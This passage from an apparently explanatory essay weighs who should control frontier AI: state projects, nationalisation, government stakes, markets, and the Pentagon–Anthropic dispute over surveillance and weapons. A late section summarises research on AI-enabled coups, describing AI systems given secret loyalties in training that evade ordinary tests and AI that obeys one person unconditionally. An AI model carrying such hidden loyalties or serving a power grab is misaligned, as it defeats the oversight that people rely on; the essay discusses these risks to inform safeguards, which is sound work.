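3. A start-up's chief executive should not command such a weapon, whereas the government has a chain of command, courts and a legislature.
4. A secure lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe.

He expected the companies to take part as partners, in roughly the way that Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon.

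The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its leading recommendation in November 2024. It asked Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. The commission suggested multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others. This approach is closer to the OSRD's way of buying research than to Groves's factories.

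The research group Forethought argued tentatively against merging developers into a single project in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between American developers, but it could intensify the race with China. One site might be easier to guard, but it would be a more valuable target, and moving everyone there would take time. Forethought's main objection was that a merger would concentrate power. Several developers can check one another, and their customers can switch between them, but whoever controlled a single project might have abilities that nobody else could match or even inspect.

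Aschenbrenner argues that the constitution already limits the people who would control a single project. That holds for public programs, but much less for secret ones. Harry Truman, who was vice president in early 1945, did not learn what the Manhattan Project was building until after he became president. The case for a single project therefore depends on outside oversight that its secrecy would make difficult. Forethought considered it more useful to improve how one project or several would be governed than to push hard for either option.

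### Public ownership

Ackerman wants the public to take over the frontier AI companies without paying for them. He thinks a handful of untrustworthy oligarchs control a weapon of mass destruction, while almost everyone else cannot see what happens in their laboratories. He calls this a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act. He also distrusts rules written by the companies. His example is a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release does not really permit the deaths below it, but he is right that the company chose a high one.

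Ackerman's plan has a legal problem because the Defense Production Act lets a president direct contracts and supplies, which is different from transferring ownership. The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Paying anything close to that would be the bailout he says he never wants.

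A deeper problem is that he fears an industry that is "embedding itself within the Security State", yet he would hand that whole industry to the government that runs the security state. He could reply that voters can remove a government, whereas most of them have no say in who owns OpenAI. That is a real advantage of public ownership, but the new owner would also be the government that punished Anthropic for its restrictions.

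Government stakes are a milder form of public ownership. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies. Trump said in June that he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss giving something back to the public. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) recounts a July Financial Times report that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in itself, worth about $42.6 billion. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. He suspects the companies would be paying Trump to leave them alone.

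Such a small stake would not settle who should have the last word, but it would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions as a regulator. Suppose that delaying a model for safety tests cut OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $426 million, and one with a 50% stake would lose $4.26 billion. The potential loss would give officials a new reason not to order the delay, though they might still do so.

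### Keeping the state out

In his R Street article, Adam Thierer opposes both nationalization and softer forms of state control such as government stakes in companies. In his view, competing firms discover which ideas work, whereas government owners would choose which companies to support, which technical designs to develop and which uses to allow. He thinks the history of communications technology shows that state control endangers competition and free speech. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

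The argument is strong against ownership but applies less to procurement, where the Pentagon is a customer. On Thierer's premises, sellers should be free to set their terms and buyers to go elsewhere, which would support both Anthropic's right to refuse and the Pentagon's right to leave. Those premises would be hard to reconcile with the order Hegseth first announced, barring every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

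The premise about competition also fits the market for AI applications better than the market for frontier models. Thousands of firms can build a product on top of Claude or Gemini, but very few can pay to train a frontier model. Thierer notes that some AI companies favour government partnerships, and OpenAI's offer of a stake is an example. If a large company sees friendly officials as protection against smaller rivals, leaving it alone will not keep the government out of the industry.

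### Old laws and removable leaders

The table compares how each answer handles three problems: a use that is lawful only because the law is out of date, the removal of whoever decides, and the concentration of power.

| Who has the last word? | What happens if the law is out of date? | Who can remove the decision-maker? | Where would power gather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | The use goes ahead until Congress acts | Voters, or Congress by impeachment | The executive branch |
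| Developer | The developer can exclude the use from its own product | Its board and shareholders; customers can leave | A few companies, if most set the same limits |
| Individual employees | Each person can refuse to help | Nobody; each decides only for themselves | Almost nowhere |
| Government, with companies obliged to help | The use goes ahead while the debate continues | Voters | The executive branch and its main suppliers |
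| One state-led project | Its officials decide, perhaps in secret | The president, and voters if they learn enough | A single project |
| Government as owner | The government decides as both owner and user | Voters | The government, which would also be customer and regulator |
| Buyers and sellers in a market | The contract settles it, unless a general law does | Shareholders; customers can leave | The few companies that can afford to train frontier models |

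The law is most clearly outdated on purchased data. OpenAI's amended contract forbids deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. Thezvi quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman and Pentagon official, on how a hostile government lawyer might get around this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines surveillance as, roughly, intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that analysing purchased records is not surveillance. The lawyer could also say that tracking and monitoring imply something ongoing, so a single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would be neither. Carson still thought the clause was an improvement if officials applied it in good faith.

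According to thezvi, whose sources are partly private, the Pentagon was ready to compromise on much of the wording in its last talks with Anthropic but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is right, the two sides were closer on weapons than their public statements suggested, and outdated law was the main obstacle.

Congress could remove that obstacle for every supplier at once. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Senate never voted on it. A company's restriction is a poor substitute for such a law because it covers only one product, but it can take effect the same day.

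Decision-makers in companies and governments are removed in different ways. Voters can replace a president at the next election, but that may be almost four years away, and they can judge only the conduct they know about. Most citizens have no vote at Anthropic or Google, but a customer can leave quickly, as the Pentagon did. Company boards are not always effective either. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A single state-led project would give customers no alternative supplier and the public little information to judge it by.

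### How few people it would take to seize power

The most general argument for spreading control around comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to process the orders, and enough of them may refuse to make the attempt fail. If AI systems did that work, a small group would no longer need those people's consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways this could happen:

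- The systems are openly loyal to one person, such as a head of state who replaces officers with AI that always obeys.
- The systems have secret loyalties, which someone put there during training and which ordinary tests miss.
- A small group has exclusive access to abilities in areas such as hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else can match.

Presidents, generals and company executives could all use these methods, so the danger is not a reason to prefer giving the last word to either a state or a company. In his January essay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Amodei asked for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". A government is best placed to create an open loyalty, because it commands the forces in which the systems would serve, and a developer is best placed to create a secret one, because it trains the model. Michael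 had little evidence for this worry about Anthropic, but it is a reasonable worry about any vendor.

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards that include having outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several groups access to the strongest capabilities, and building military AI that refuses illegal orders. The audits would take time, but Hegseth's strategy orders officials to give the military access to new models within 30 days of public release and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

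Hegseth and Amodei could both accept a model that refuses illegal orders, because an any-lawful-use clause does not cover an order to fire on peaceful protesters. But someone has to train the model to recognise such orders, and the model will sometimes be wrong. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's broad reading of the 2018 law, that training could also count as a supply-chain risk, though the Pentagon could avoid this by asking for the refusal in the contract.

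### Which disagreements are about facts

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. Tests could show how often Claude misidentifies a target compared with a tired soldier. Evidence could also show whether Anthropic's restrictions ever blocked an operation. Anthropic said in February that, as far as it knew, they had not affected a single government mission. Whether a single project would protect model weights better than several companies can is also a factual question, though it is harder to test.

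Amodei's stated objections to autonomous weapons would be met if models became reliable enough and proper oversight and guardrails existed. Michael's objection concerns authority, which is a question of values, so he would still think the Pentagon should decide when to use models even if they became less reliable. Better models and guardrails could therefore lead Anthropic to agree to a use without settling who is entitled to decide.

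In his strategy, Hegseth tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Part of that judgement is a forecast about China and about how models fail. The rest is a view about how much danger to accept for the sake of a lead, and people with the same forecasts could disagree about it. Aschenbrenner and Forethought also differ partly over a forecast, how likely China is to steal the technology, and partly over whether losing to China would be worse than losing control of their own government.

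If the law required a warrant for purchased data, mass analysis of that data would be illegal, and Hegseth and Amodei could agree on surveillance without agreeing on principle. They would be more sharply divided if Congress openly debated mass surveillance of Americans and authorized it. Amodei could no longer say that the law had not caught up. He would have to rely entirely on the claim that such surveillance violates fundamental rights, and Anthropic would be refusing something that elected legislators had deliberately approved. Under Thayer's concession that a company may decline the government's business, Anthropic could still refuse. The remaining disagreement would be over whether the government may respond by ending only the contract or also Anthropic's business with everyone else who sells to the military.
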